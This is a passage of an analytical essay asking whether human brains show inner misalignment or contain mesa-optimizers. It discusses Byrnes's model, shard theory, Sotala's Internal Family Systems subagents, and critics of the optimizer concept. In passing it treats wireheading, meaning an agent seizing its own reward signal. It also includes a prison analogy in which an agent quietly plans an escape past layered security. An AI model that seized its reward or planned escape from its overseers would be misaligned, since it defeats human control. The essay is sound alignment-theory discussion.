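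Byrnes lists several causes of inner misalignment, including ambiguous rewards. A child who gets punished for lying might learn to dislike lying, or might learn to dislike getting caught. Both lessons fit every punishment so far, and they lead to different behavior only when the child has a chance to lie undetected. New ideas make this problem worse, because the value function has to evaluate an unfamiliar plan by matching parts of it to old ones.

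Another cause is *wrong credit assignment*, where the value function credits or blames the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines that a woman, Tessa, punches him in the stomach and he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. He would then feel uneasy around Jessa, who did nothing. Superstitions are a more familiar example. Credit can go only to concepts the person already has, so someone who lacks the right concept will attach the reward to the nearest available one.

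*Changes in concepts* can also cause trouble. If a religious woman has spent years trying to get into heaven and then stops believing it exists, her goal no longer refers to anything, and it isn't obvious what she will want instead. Finally, people can interfere with their own learning, for instance because they disapprove of one of their desires.

This notion of failure is much broader than the strict one, because an inaccurate value function is enough. Someone who dislikes olives because of one bad olive, and would enjoy them if she tried them again, is inner-misaligned with respect to olives. Inner alignment failures in Byrnes's sense are therefore much easier to demonstrate in human brains, and much less alarming.

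### The person who avoids the drug

Byrnes's best-known example reverses Scholl's suggestion about addiction. In it, an alien who wants us to take a certain drug has designed our brains with an innate system that detects the drug's chemical signature and makes us want more. This usually works, but one woman understands the system and doesn't want to crave the drug, so she never tries it. Byrnes calls this a prototypical inner alignment failure, because her current goals have led her to avoid the experience that would have changed them. A user who tries the drug and gets hooked is doing what the innate reward was designed to make him do.

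The example follows from his definition. Taking the drug would bring a large innate reward, but the woman's value function rates the plan as bad. She can maintain this mismatch because the craving comes from taking the drug, not from thinking about it. Byrnes adds that practically every "productivity hack" is a scheme to manipulate one's own future rewards. Leaving a phone at home in order to finish an essay would be another case.

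The reversal depends on the total reward over time. A real drug user may also face withdrawal, illness and the loss of his job. If the woman refuses the drug because she foresees these, her low valuation of it may be an accurate forecast of reward over time, in which case there is no failure in Byrnes's sense either. The alien example avoids this complication by assuming that the reward system favours the drug.

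Still, the example shows that "failure" here means failure by the reward system's standard. Most people would say the woman who stays off the drug has succeeded. Scholl listed addiction, OCD and anorexia together as things that had gone wrong with people, but inner misalignment in Byrnes's sense also includes some very sensible behavior.

### The dilemma about seizing the reward signal

Byrnes argues that perfect inner alignment would be bad for us in one respect. Suppose a surgeon can fit a woman with a device that holds her reward signal at its maximum forever. If her value function predicts reward with complete accuracy, the operation looks better to her than any other plan, so she has it. AI researchers call seizing one's own reward signal *wireheading*. If the operation doesn't appeal to her, her value function is getting the reward wrong, which is inner misalignment by definition. Byrnes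 calls this dilemma a "Catch-22".

The problem is closely related to ambiguous rewards. Whatever rewards a person has received, "I like getting reward" is always one of the lessons consistent with them.

Byrnes avoids this problem by not treating inner alignment as the goal. When the value function changes, he asks whether the change brings it closer to what the designer intended. A change that makes the device more attractive improves the value function's predictions of reward, but he still counts it as bad. This works for AI because an AI has a designer. For people, the standard would have to be either evolutionary fitness or what the person herself endorses, and these often conflict, as when someone endorses using contraception that lowers her fitness. So finding that someone's learned values differ from her innate rewards doesn't by itself show whether anything is wrong with her.

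### The salt experiment

Byrnes has most often illustrated his model with an experiment from Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. The rats in it had never been short of salt. From time to time, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, straight into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, some pressing themselves against the far wall.

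Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again, with no salt and no sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffing and nibbling it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. The rats had always found the salt disgusting, and they had not tasted it since the injections. When their salt levels had returned to normal some days later, the salt lever became partly repellent again.

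A value function that only stores past results can't explain this, because every past result was bad. Robinson and Berridge explain it with a formula in which the brain works out how attractive a cue is at the moment the animal meets it:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the learned value of the cue, κ represents the animal's current bodily state, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes next. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −2 and nothing follows. If salt hunger raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3 and the cue is worth +1. The lever that predicted nothing stayed unattractive, so κ has to be specific to cues for salt, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain restricts it to those cues.

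Byrnes thinks the rats' Thought Assessors made the same prediction before and after the injections, roughly that salt was about to arrive, but the innate response to that prediction changed. A circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem follows a rule such as "if short of salt and about to taste it, issue a positive signal". Salt deficiency can kill, so it makes sense that evolution supplied this rule rather than leaving it to trial and error. In the terms used above, the steering subsystem overrode a learned value that was out of date.

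He contrasts this with an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats didn't favour the sugar-water lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Without that experience, an innate preference for drinking when thirsty apparently didn't affect their choice.

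Byrnes explains the difference mainly by how many steps away the reward was. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, after eight seconds, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of bodily reactions extend only a few steps ahead, while predictions of value extend much further. In a related finding, rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the food lever but seldom opened the flap to the food. Dickinson had a similar experience after he ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off to buy more watermelon and felt nauseous only when he got near the stalls.

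Dickinson and Balleine's rats are a small, clear case of inner misalignment in Byrnes's sense, because they undervalued sugar water that would have rewarded them. They were also ignorant of its value, and drinking it while thirsty was enough to teach them.

Byrnes's first attempt to interpret the salt result, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), now carries a notice from him saying that it has "lots of mistakes and confusions". He also gives a rival explanation. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their ordinary feed probably tasted a little salty. If so, their value functions could have learned that salt is good when a rat needs it, and then generalized to a much saltier taste. Byrnes thinks this is less likely, but the experiment doesn't exclude it.

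The behaviour itself looks reliable, even though Robinson and Berridge tested only 12 rats. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in another. When the rats could later enter both compartments, with no drinks in either, those short of salt preferred the salt compartment and the others preferred the water compartment. Reversing which rats were short of salt reversed the preferences.

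*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) adds recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Their activity fell below baseline when normal rats tasted a salty solution. After salt depletion, the salty taste raised it to higher peaks than sugar did. These recordings are consistent with the idea that innate circuits set the reward according to what the body needs, but they don't locate those circuits. Neither do Robinson and Berridge's brain measurements, which used Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. Fos increased greatly in both the midbrain and the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem.

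### How well neuroscience supports the division

The salt experiment supports one half of Byrnes's view, that innate circuits assess what the rest of the brain has learned to expect. It doesn't test the other half, that planning is innate, because a rat can nibble a lever without a plan. Most of the wider evidence also supports the first half more than the second.

The Asterisk essay collects much of this evidence. Its author is sympathetic to Byrnes and proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialized training signals into the brain. The essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if these regions contain many special-purpose circuits while the cortex repeats a more general design. Other laboratories have found circuits for loneliness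 and for mating in the mouse hypothalamus. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This looks like a simple version of a system with many separate predictors, each trained by its own signal.

This is good evidence that reward is more elaborate than a single number for food or pain, but weaker evidence that the brain divides cleanly. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing and body temperature, and might need many cell types for that alone. The essay describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

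Its songbird example also complicates the view that reward is innate. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorized one. The urge to copy may be innate, but the reward depends on a song that the bird had to learn. Byrnes can accommodate this because Thought Assessors feed into the reward signal in his model. But then learning partly determines what steers the learner, which makes it harder to use "innate reward" as a fixed standard for judging learned values.

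The cortex isn't perfectly uniform, either. In a comment on *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (Berg, 2021), Byrnes accepts that it has perhaps 180 distinguishable regions, with different connections and learning settings. He says he stopped using the phrase "blank slate" because it gave people the wrong idea. These regional differences are compatible with his view, and they arguably help the claim that the genome supplies a planner, because they give the genome more ways to specify one.

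### Scholl's reply

In the original discussion, Scholl asked whether a steered optimizer differed from a mesa-optimizer mainly because it kept receiving reward from outside, which limited what it could turn into. If so, he saw a difficulty, because in the simulations of meta-reinforcement learning, the inner learner went on learning after the outer reward signal had stopped. He also doubted that dopamine labels more than a small part of what goes through prefrontal cortex. For example, he wasn't sure how many of the concepts in his working memory as he typed his comment had a label.

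The simulations don't show, however, that the network can learn what is rewarding without information about reward. Even with its weights frozen, it received the result of each action as an input.

Byrnes replied that continuing reward was only part of the difference. He also doubted that training would spontaneously produce a planner good enough to compete with a purpose-built one. This second disagreement matters more, and neither of them had direct evidence from brains to settle it. The two-step simulations and Hattori and colleagues' mouse experiments also leave open whether a child's brain acquires planning through reward or starts out with it.

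Byrnes conceded much of the second point. He thinks nearly every thought occurs because its predicted reward beat that of the alternatives, but that circuits outside the cortex rarely check the prediction. Innate circuits can detect pain or a long drop, but they can't detect good writing because they don't process language. Someone who enjoys writing good sentences has learned to value them for their own sake, perhaps because they once brought approval, and can then make elaborate plans to write more of them. Byrnes expects occasional reward from outside the cortex to keep such goals roughly consistent with innate reward, since a writer whose sentences never impress anyone may eventually stop polishing them.

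## The view that a mind is made of many learned agents

In Byrnes's model, a writer's love of good sentences is a learned value that her single planner consults. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner would describe it as a circuit that was built by reward, has something like a goal of its own, and competes with other circuits to influence her plans. They published this account, *shard theory*, in 2022, when Pope was a computer science doctoral student and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) defines a *shard* as an influence on decisions that was formed by past rewards and is activated by particular contexts. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, introduces shard theory as a perspective focused on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. In the theory, evolution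 matters mainly because it produced the reward circuitry.

### How a shard forms

Turner gives the example of a simple circuit that produces reward when a hungry person tastes sugar. Suppose a baby waving her arm happens to grab a lollipop and gets it into her mouth. The circuit fires, and her brain strengthens whatever neural activity had just led to the reward. The next time she sees a lollipop, she is a little more likely to reach for it. At this stage, her reaching is only a learned reaction and involves no planning.

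As she gets older, she learns to predict that her grandmother's drawer will have lollipops in it. Thoughts about the drawer now come shortly before the reward, so the reward strengthens them too. Eventually the circuit affects her planning, and when something reminds her of lollipops, plans that end with her getting one become more attractive. CHAI's summary describes the same process in someone whose friend smiles at a joke. The smile is rewarding, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend.

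As a rough illustration, let s<sub>i</sub>(p) be how strongly shard i favours plan p, and let a<sub>i</sub>(c) be how active that shard is in context c. The plan's total appeal is then

$$\text{appeal}(p \mid c) = \sum_i a_i(c)\, s_i(p).$$

Suppose the girl can walk to the sweet shop, which her lollipop shard favours by 3, or meet a friend in the park, which her friendship shard favours by 2. At home the two shards have activations of 0.2 and 0.8, so the shop scores 0.6 and the park 1.6. If she passes the shop window and the activations change to 0.9 and 0.3, the shop scores 2.7 and the park 0.6, so she changes her mind without having learned anything new.

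Given this formula, calling shards agents may also be misleading, because a single process could generate the plans and add up the scores. The shards would then be terms in one value function, much as in Byrnes's model. To be an optimizer in the strict sense, a shard would have to search for plans itself. *Shard Theory*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, claims that large neural networks can contain quite intelligent shards, which we can model as negotiating with each other, and suggests that this might explain *akrasia*, or acting against one's better judgment. But modeling shards this way doesn't show that they search for plans, since we can also model two trees as competing for light, and trees don't plan.

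ErisApprentice (2024) argues in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* that shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences that may make the learning of values less local. For example, a woman who gives up meat for moral reasons usually gives it up at home, in restaurants and at her parents' house at the same time, without being rewarded separately in each place. Other critics think that people acquire most of their abstract values through language and social life, or that the theory needs to explain how genes influence values.

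### Why a shard would tend to last

Pope thinks these circuits perpetuate themselves. In the weaker form of this claim, they do so without foresight. If the lollipop shard gets the girl to the sweet shop, she tastes more sugar, which strengthens the shard. A circuit that never leads to reward isn't strengthened and may fade. After some years, many of the remaining circuits will be ones that keep leading to their own reinforcement.

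Pope also makes the stronger claim that the circuits someone uses to think about dogs exist only because there are dogs to think about. He suggests that these circuits would resist a future without dogs, even if something better replaced the dogs. He uses this to explain why people want the future to keep much of the present world, and why they come to care about new things as they get to know them.

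However, a woman with a phobia of spiders also has circuits for thinking about spiders, and she would be glad never to see one again. Pope allows that a person's other values can outweigh a single circuit, which covers this case. But then we can't use the principle to predict what she will want to keep. The weaker claim fits this case better, because avoiding spiders brings relief, which reinforces the avoidance.

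### If misalignment produced everything people value

Pope argues that human values result from an inner alignment failure with respect to both evolution and the reward circuitry that evolution gave us. People don't aim to spread their genes, and most wouldn't choose to wirehead. In Turner's example, a girl's sugar circuit would be most active if she stimulated it by any means available, including an electrical current on her taste buds. But she wants lollipops because she has only ever activated the circuit with them.

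This is a failure in Byrnes's sense, but not in the strict sense unless the shards are optimizers. The argument also depends on reward being an objective that a brain could be aligned with, which some critics deny.

Pope added that humans are the only systems known to have human values, so this kind of failure is the only process known to have produced them. He found this encouraging for AI, because it suggested that researchers could look for a failure that leads to good values instead of trying to prevent every failure. One commenter replied that such a failure can presumably happen again, but nobody should expect it to produce the same values, just as nobody should expect a gun's second bullet to hit its first.

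Turner replies to such worries that the process may not be very fragile. He and Pope think that what looks like one very complicated set of human values comes from bargains between many fairly simple circuits. He asks us to imagine a version of ourselves who grew up with the innate rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped. Turner expects the two versions to get along, since one part of the galaxy could have bunnies and another could have spiders.

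This is a problem for Scholl's suggestion about addiction and OCD. If inner alignment failure also explains friendship, stamp collecting and a sense of justice, then it doesn't distinguish someone addicted to heroin from anyone else. Something else must make the addiction a disorder, perhaps the harm it does or the person's wish not to want the drug.

Shard theory's own criterion could be that one shard wins in nearly every context and the others have lost their influence. But testing this would require measuring a shard's strength separately from the choices it is supposed to explain. If the only evidence that a person's heroin shard is strong is that they keep taking heroin, calling the shard strong only redescribes the addiction.

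### Sotala's robot and Internal Family Systems

Kaj Sotala, another writer on LessWrong, began a series of posts on multi-agent models of mind in January 2019, three years before shard theory. His *Sequence introduction* calls the usual picture of a person as one agent with beliefs and goals a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details underneath. In much of the series, Sotala tries to make sense of *Internal Family Systems* (IFS), the therapy Scholl mentioned, which he had at first dismissed as nonsense.

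IFS therapists distinguish three kinds of troubled parts. *Exiles* hold painful memories, such as a romantic rejection. *Managers* try to keep those memories from surfacing, perhaps by stopping the person from asking anyone out. *Firefighters* react when a memory surfaces anyway, for instance by getting the person drunk. IFS therapists also believe that everyone has a calm and compassionate *Self*, which can gain the trust of the managers and firefighters and then help the exiles. Sotala interprets the Self as the state of a mind in which no part has disproportionate control.

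In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), Sotala tries to show that a robot built on ordinary machine learning principles could end up with similar parts. If the robot burns its finger on a stove, it stores the event, along with the moments before it, and uses them to train a *fear model* that raises an alarm in similar situations. The fear model corresponds to an exile. The robot then gets a manager, which learns to predict what would set off the alarm and blocks actions that would lead to it. If the alarm goes off anyway, a firefighter tries to end it as quickly as possible.

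These parts act by voting on what enters the *global workspace*. This term comes from a neuroscientific theory on which the brain has a limited shared store whose contents are roughly what we are conscious of. At each step, the robot draws one proposal at random, with odds in proportion to the votes. It carries out an intention only if that intention stays in the workspace for several steps. If the intention to make breakfast has v votes, its rivals have w votes and the draws are independent, the chance that it wins k draws in a row is

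$$\left(\frac{v}{v+w}\right)^{k}.$$

With 6 votes against 4, breakfast has a 0.22 chance of winning three draws in a row. If a manager adds 10 votes to the other side, breakfast's share of the votes halves and its chance of winning all three draws falls to 0.027, an eighth of what it was. Sotala uses this design to explain some procrastination. A manager can block a plan by supporting almost anything else, and the person notices only that she keeps getting distracted.

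The model also allows something close to an inner alignment failure, the goodharting that Scholl had in mind. The managers and firefighters learn to keep the alarm quiet, which isn't the same as keeping the robot safe. If thinking about a dangerous place sets off the alarm, a manager may learn to block the thought, and then the robot can't think clearly about the danger.

### Parts as bidders

Later in the series, in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala connects the voting to research on the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum and helps select actions. In one model he cites, many brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against an action, and the strongest bid causes the others to be inhibited. He imagines someone eating in a restaurant at Jurassic Park when two velociraptors charge in. The hunger system's bid had been the strongest, but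 the threat system now makes a much stronger one, and the person runs.

Habits can also make bids. If Sotala has a habit of checking his phone whenever he is bored, boredom triggers a bid to look at it, and a more goal-directed system may bid to let his mind wander. He concludes that akrasia is disagreement between subagents.

The post quotes a long passage from *The Society of Mind*, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. His anger kept him going for a while. He describes this as his agency for Work using Anger to stop Sleep. Work needed this indirect method, he argues, because evolution must have removed its direct connections to Sleep. If Work could simply switch off Sleep, we would quickly wear out our bodies. Anger and Sleep, at least, are presumably innate, so a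 mind could be a society in Minsky's sense even if none of its agents were learned.

### Which parts search and which react

Sotala defines an agent very broadly. An agent needs values, a model of the world and a search process, but a fixed table of responses counts as a minimal case of all three, so a thermostat is literally an agent. A thermostat, like a bottle cap, isn't an optimizer in the strict sense, so each part in Sotala's model has to be checked separately to see whether it is an optimizer.

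| Part | What it does | Does it search? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default planner | Proposes the actions it predicts will bring the most reward | Yes | The robot's designer |
| Fear model (exile) | Recognizes signs of a past catastrophe and raises an alarm | No | Training on stored memories |
| Manager | Predicts what would set off the alarm, blocks it and promotes something else | Possibly | Training, in a slot the designer provided |
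| Firefighter | Once the alarm sounds, supports whatever has stopped it before | Probably not | Past success in stopping the alarm |
| Habit | Responds to a cue with a fixed bid | No | Repetition and reward |

Only the default planner clearly searches, and the robot had it from the start. The manager is the best candidate for a learned optimizer, because it predicts consequences and has a goal other than reward. But it could work by rejecting one proposal at a time, which is much simpler than searching for the best one. And if it learns to vote for making dinner because doing so has kept the robot away from the stove before, it is learning through ordinary reinforcement.

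The robot also has managers only because its imaginary designer added them. Sotala says that standard reinforcement learning should in theory learn to avoid the alarm without a manager, though it might take a very long time. The example therefore shows how an engineer could build a mind with competing parts, but it gives much less reason to think that reward-driven learning would produce such parts in a brain that lacked them.

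The model can also explain too much. Sotala imagines a man called Eric who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so he developed a part that agrees to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second part keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third part causes exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse. If Eric had become energetic and sociable instead, we could have explained that just as easily with a different third part.

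### Mechanism or a way of introspecting

People who use IFS disagree about what a part is. Richard Schwartz, who founded the therapy, says in *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'* (Kseib, 2021) that people are born with their parts and that trauma forces some of them into destructive roles. If he is right, learning changes the parts' roles but doesn't create the parts, so they aren't shards. *Internal family systems therapy*, an article from the Australian Psychological Society, describes parts as "independent, living, breathing entities".

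Sotala is more cautious. *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022) describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. One example is a "confuser" part, which distracts someone from unpleasant thoughts. Sotala suggests that the person once happened to get confused while upset, the confusion brought relief, and the brain learned to repeat it. The stored pattern may include other feelings from that time, so if the person was six, a therapist who talks to this part is in a sense talking to a six-year-old. But on this account the confuser is a memory with a trigger, and it doesn't search for new ways to cause confusion.

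Sotala has also written that we can think of parts as different sets of beliefs that the same system uses one at a time. MacIver (2021), in *My conception of parts work*, describes "stuck modes", bundles of emotional reactions that are useful to think of as person-like. On either account, a mind could have serious conflicts even if it contained only one optimizer.

A commenter on Sotala's robot post argued that reinforcement can explain exiles, managers and firefighters without dividing the mind into agents. Everyone has experiences too painful to repeat, the commenter said, and any behaviour that keeps them out of mind brings relief, which reinforces it. Sotala replied that reinforcement alone wouldn't lead us to expect someone to dread losing social standing and also keep doing things that lose it. The commenter thought it would, because immediate relief reinforces behaviour more strongly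 than later harm discourages it, and nothing in reinforcement learning makes a person's habits consistent with each other. The commenter seems to be right, since the same explanation works for someone who drinks tonight and regrets it tomorrow.

Sotala's other defence is that the two descriptions often lead to the same predictions, and that people find it easier to reason about agents. He compares the mind to a parliament, which we can treat as one decision-maker, although we would understand its votes better if we knew about the members and their deals. This is a good reason to talk about parts, but if both descriptions predict the same behaviour, we can't use that behaviour to show that the parts are separate optimizers.

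Introspection doesn't settle the matter either. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: The Others Within Us* explains that an IFS client is supposed to discover a part, not invent it. A client might find that the part sabotaging her relationship is a snake called Sabby, who says she has been protecting the client from heartbreak and may refuse a bargain. This sounds like meeting another agent, but Sotala points out that some novelists also experience their characters as real people who speak to them, even in the supermarket. He suggests that the brain may use its machinery for understanding other people to represent its own conflicts. His own parts feel more like bodily sensations and fragments of desire.

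Talking about parts of the mind can still help people learn something true about themselves. One participant in the discussion described people at rationality workshops who wanted to force themselves to work harder. When they imagined that the part resisting work was intelligent and might be right, they realized they hated their jobs. The commenter who rejected parts would instead ask such a person to imagine working harder and notice how it felt. Both methods can reveal that someone hates her job, so the discovery isn't evidence that the resistance came from a separate agent.

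### What the trials of IFS show

In 2019, Sotala found "conspicuously little" peer-reviewed evidence for IFS beyond a few pilot studies. Matuschak's *Internal family systems* describes one of these, a 2017 trial in which Haddock and colleagues compared IFS with cognitive behavioural therapy in 37 female college students with depression. Symptoms declined in both groups, and the researchers found no significant difference in the size or speed of the decline.

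This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two therapies are equally good. If the 37 people were split about evenly, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were around 0.9 standard deviations, which would be very large for two talking therapies. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the women would have improved without either treatment.

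The Australian Psychological Society's article reports a more striking result, that 92% of participants in a study no longer met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder a month after treatment. This figure alone doesn't show how much of the recovery was due to IFS, because some people recover with time or would respond to any attentive therapist.

The commenter who objected to parts works with clients on similar problems. He also thinks people enjoy turning their problems into parts because it feels validating, and then need to be weaned off the habit before they can make progress. This is one practitioner's impression, and he has a rival method.

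Even excellent results from large trials wouldn't show that parts are agents, because a therapy can work when its description of the mind is wrong. CBT doesn't ask patients to negotiate with their parts, yet the women who received it improved too. Sotala thinks IFS works because it brings a painful memory to mind together with an experience of being cared for, which lets the brain revise what it learned from the original event. That could happen whether or not the memory belongs to a subagent.

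## The view that the concept does not fit brains

If the term "mesa-optimizer" doesn't describe a real kind of thing, even a complete map of the brain's connections wouldn't tell us whether the brain contains one. Scholl raised this doubt about his own suggestion, and critics of the concept have developed it further. Some argue that people don't search for actions in the way the 2019 definition requires. Others deny that the brain has a base objective, or that there is a fact about where one optimizer stops and another starts.

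### What carving at the joints requires

Plato compared good classification to butchery that cuts an animal at its joints. Philosophers call a category that follows real divisions a *natural kind*. On one common account, the members of a natural kind share a mechanism that explains their other similarities. What we learn about some members then helps us predict how the rest will behave, and a treatment that acts on the mechanism in one case should work in others.

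Scurvy fits this account well. Everyone with scurvy lacks vitamin C, and the deficiency causes the bleeding gums, the fatigue and the wounds that won't heal, so oranges help every patient. Dropsy, an old name for swelling from excess fluid, turned out to be a symptom of several diseases. It can come from a failing heart, diseased kidneys or a damaged liver, and foxglove helps mainly when the heart is the cause. Eighteenth-century doctors could therefore diagnose dropsy correctly and still not know how to treat it.

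If inner alignment failure has a single underlying cause, then understanding how it produces addiction should let us predict something about OCD that a general knowledge of learning wouldn't have told us, but it won't if the term only groups similar symptoms with different causes.

### Whether people search by an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that searches through options using an objective it explicitly represents. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI safety, argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that humans don't meet this definition, although they are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers. He accepts that someone who lists possible actions in a spreadsheet and picks the one with the lowest cost is optimizing. But he thinks walking around, looking for food, talking to people and working at a job mostly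 don't involve this kind of search. He estimates that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives, so most of the selection happens in whatever process suggests them.

He also doubts that the brain uses an explicit objective to compare even these few. He calls an objective explicit if an observer could easily extract it, and he predicts that extracting a consistent reward function from a human brain will be very difficult.

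Barnett thinks the definition also leaves out some real failures. In a maze game he designed, a player gets reward for opening chests and needs keys to open them. A small network might learn to follow the wall until a key comes into sight and then move towards it. To an observer, it would seem to want keys and to plan how to get them. In a maze with plenty of keys and few chests, it would keep collecting useless keys, even though it does no internal search.

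One commenter replied that even if heuristics mostly determine each decision, comparing alternatives keeps training those heuristics. The commenter also asked why an objective stored in a neural network's connections shouldn't count as explicit. The question is fair, because the definition doesn't mention how easily the objective can be extracted. In simple tasks, neuroscientists can already read the current value of an option from prefrontal neurons, as they did in the monkeys that Wang and Kurth-Nelson simulated. But this falls far short of finding a single objective that a person uses to rank a career against a holiday.

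A better reply came from a participant who asked Barnett to imagine designing a prison for three people. Alice eats, sleeps and makes friends only insofar as it helps her escape. Carol would walk out if she found an open door, but she spends her days reading and socializing. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. In the remaining hour, he spends about 30 minutes observing the guards and the building, and another 30 thinking hard about how to get out. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, which fail independently. The chance that Carol finds all five open is

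$$(1 - 0.9)^5 = 0.00001.$$

The calculation doesn't apply to Bob, because he is looking for a way to make all five fail at once. His personality is much more like Carol's, but as a security risk he is like Alice.

This example seems to me to refute the general form of Barnett's claim, because people plan some of the time, and their planning matters more than the time they spend on it would suggest.

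This defense helps Scholl less, because Bob's ability to plan may well be innate, and Bob himself does the planning. To defend the claim that a brain contains a mesa-optimizer in this way, one would need to find a learned process that itself does an hour of search a day.

Such evidence is possible, at least for artificial networks. Researchers trained a recurrent network on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that it sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level. Extra computing time improved its play, which suggests that it circled to gain time to think. A similar test on the two-step network would be better evidence of whether it searches than its choices are.

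### A thermostat, a chess program and a practised driver

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A *selection* process, such as an algorithm that tests one set of network weights after another, can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. A *control* process gets a single path through the world, and every step counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, corrects its course as it flies but can't go back and try another route. The 2019 definition covers only selection. Demski noted that it excludes things as capable as plants, which achieve complicated goals without any apparent explicit target, though he didn't call this a mistake.

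The difference affects whether we can measure optimization at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, proposed measuring how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. If X is the set of options, U scores them and x* is the one chosen, we can write this in bits as

$$-\log_2 \frac{|\{x \in X : U(x) \ge U(x^*)\}|}{|X|}.$$

A chess program that finds the best of 32 legal moves scores 5 bits of optimization power. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C has no obvious set of alternatives to score it against. We could compare it with a heater that is always on, a heater that switches at random, or no heater, and each comparison would give a different score. Demski concludes that measuring a controller's power involves a subjective choice of counterfactuals.

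| Case | Corrects its course? | Compares options internally? | Explicit target? | Optimizer in the 2019 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes, the temperature setting | No |
| Chess program | Yes, over a whole game | Yes, a great many moves | Yes, a rule for scoring positions | Yes |
| Practised driver staying in lane | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| The same driver finding a way round a closed road | Yes | Yes, a few routes | Disputed | Yes, unless "explicit" means easy to extract |

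The driver is classified differently partway through a journey, although she has the same brain throughout. For people, then, "optimizer" may be a better description of an activity than of a thing. Her skill also transfers to a hire car and an unfamiliar road, but competence in a new setting does not prove that search is involved. *Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* argues that a system can steer the world towards an objective without explicit search, and that some heuristics may keep working outside the conditions that produced them.

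In 2020, Demski applied the distinction to learned algorithms. A *mesa-searcher* looks through options, while a *mesa-controller* steers by learned rules, like a very elaborate thermostat. He thought mesa-controllers might be less worrying because they don't make strategic plans based on a model of the world. The bandit problem counts as control under his distinction because every pull wins or loses something. This supports Shah's view that a network's success at bandits is little evidence of whether it searches.

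Demski was less sure what to make of a learned algorithm that itself learns. He imagined a system that predicts the weather. If rain always comes two days at a time, the system learns that one wet day means another. If longer wet spells are more likely to continue, its forecasts improve as a spell goes on, even though its weights are frozen. If the patterns themselves keep changing, it has to work out which one currently holds, and by then it resembles a general-purpose learning algorithm. No stage introduces an obviously new kind of thing. Another participant compared the difference to the one between warm and hot water, rather than between water and ice.

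That is a good reason to doubt that "learned learner" is a natural category. Search is probably a sharper category, although Barnett and his critics could still disagree about whether a quick comparison of two routes counts as search.

### Whether the brain has a base objective

Pope suggested that human values are an inner alignment failure with respect to reward circuitry. Joe Collman objected that people have no reward of the right sort. Programmers design a reinforcement learning agent to maximize its total discounted reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, whereas people have impressions, feelings and thoughts, and then act. Collman was willing to call some part of this "a reward", but saw no justification for calling it *the* reward and treating it as people's objective.

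He argues that natural selection kept the reward signals that increased fitness given how people actually responded to them. For example, a strong liking for honey might have helped our ancestors because honey was rare and they soon got full. The same liking might have been disastrous in people who devoted their lives to maximizing the reward from honey, but if no such people existed, selection would not have weakened it for that reason. In Collman's view, reward signals did not evolve to be maximized, so it is strange to call people misaligned because they don't maximize them.

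Turner replied that the brain clearly contains innate feedback that reinforces some behaviour and favours some plans over others. This feedback gives the brain an outer criterion, and a learned optimizer's objective could differ from it. This holds whether the feedback is one number or many signals about different things. Otherwise, AI developers could prevent inner misalignment just by avoiding single-number rewards, which Turner thought absurd.

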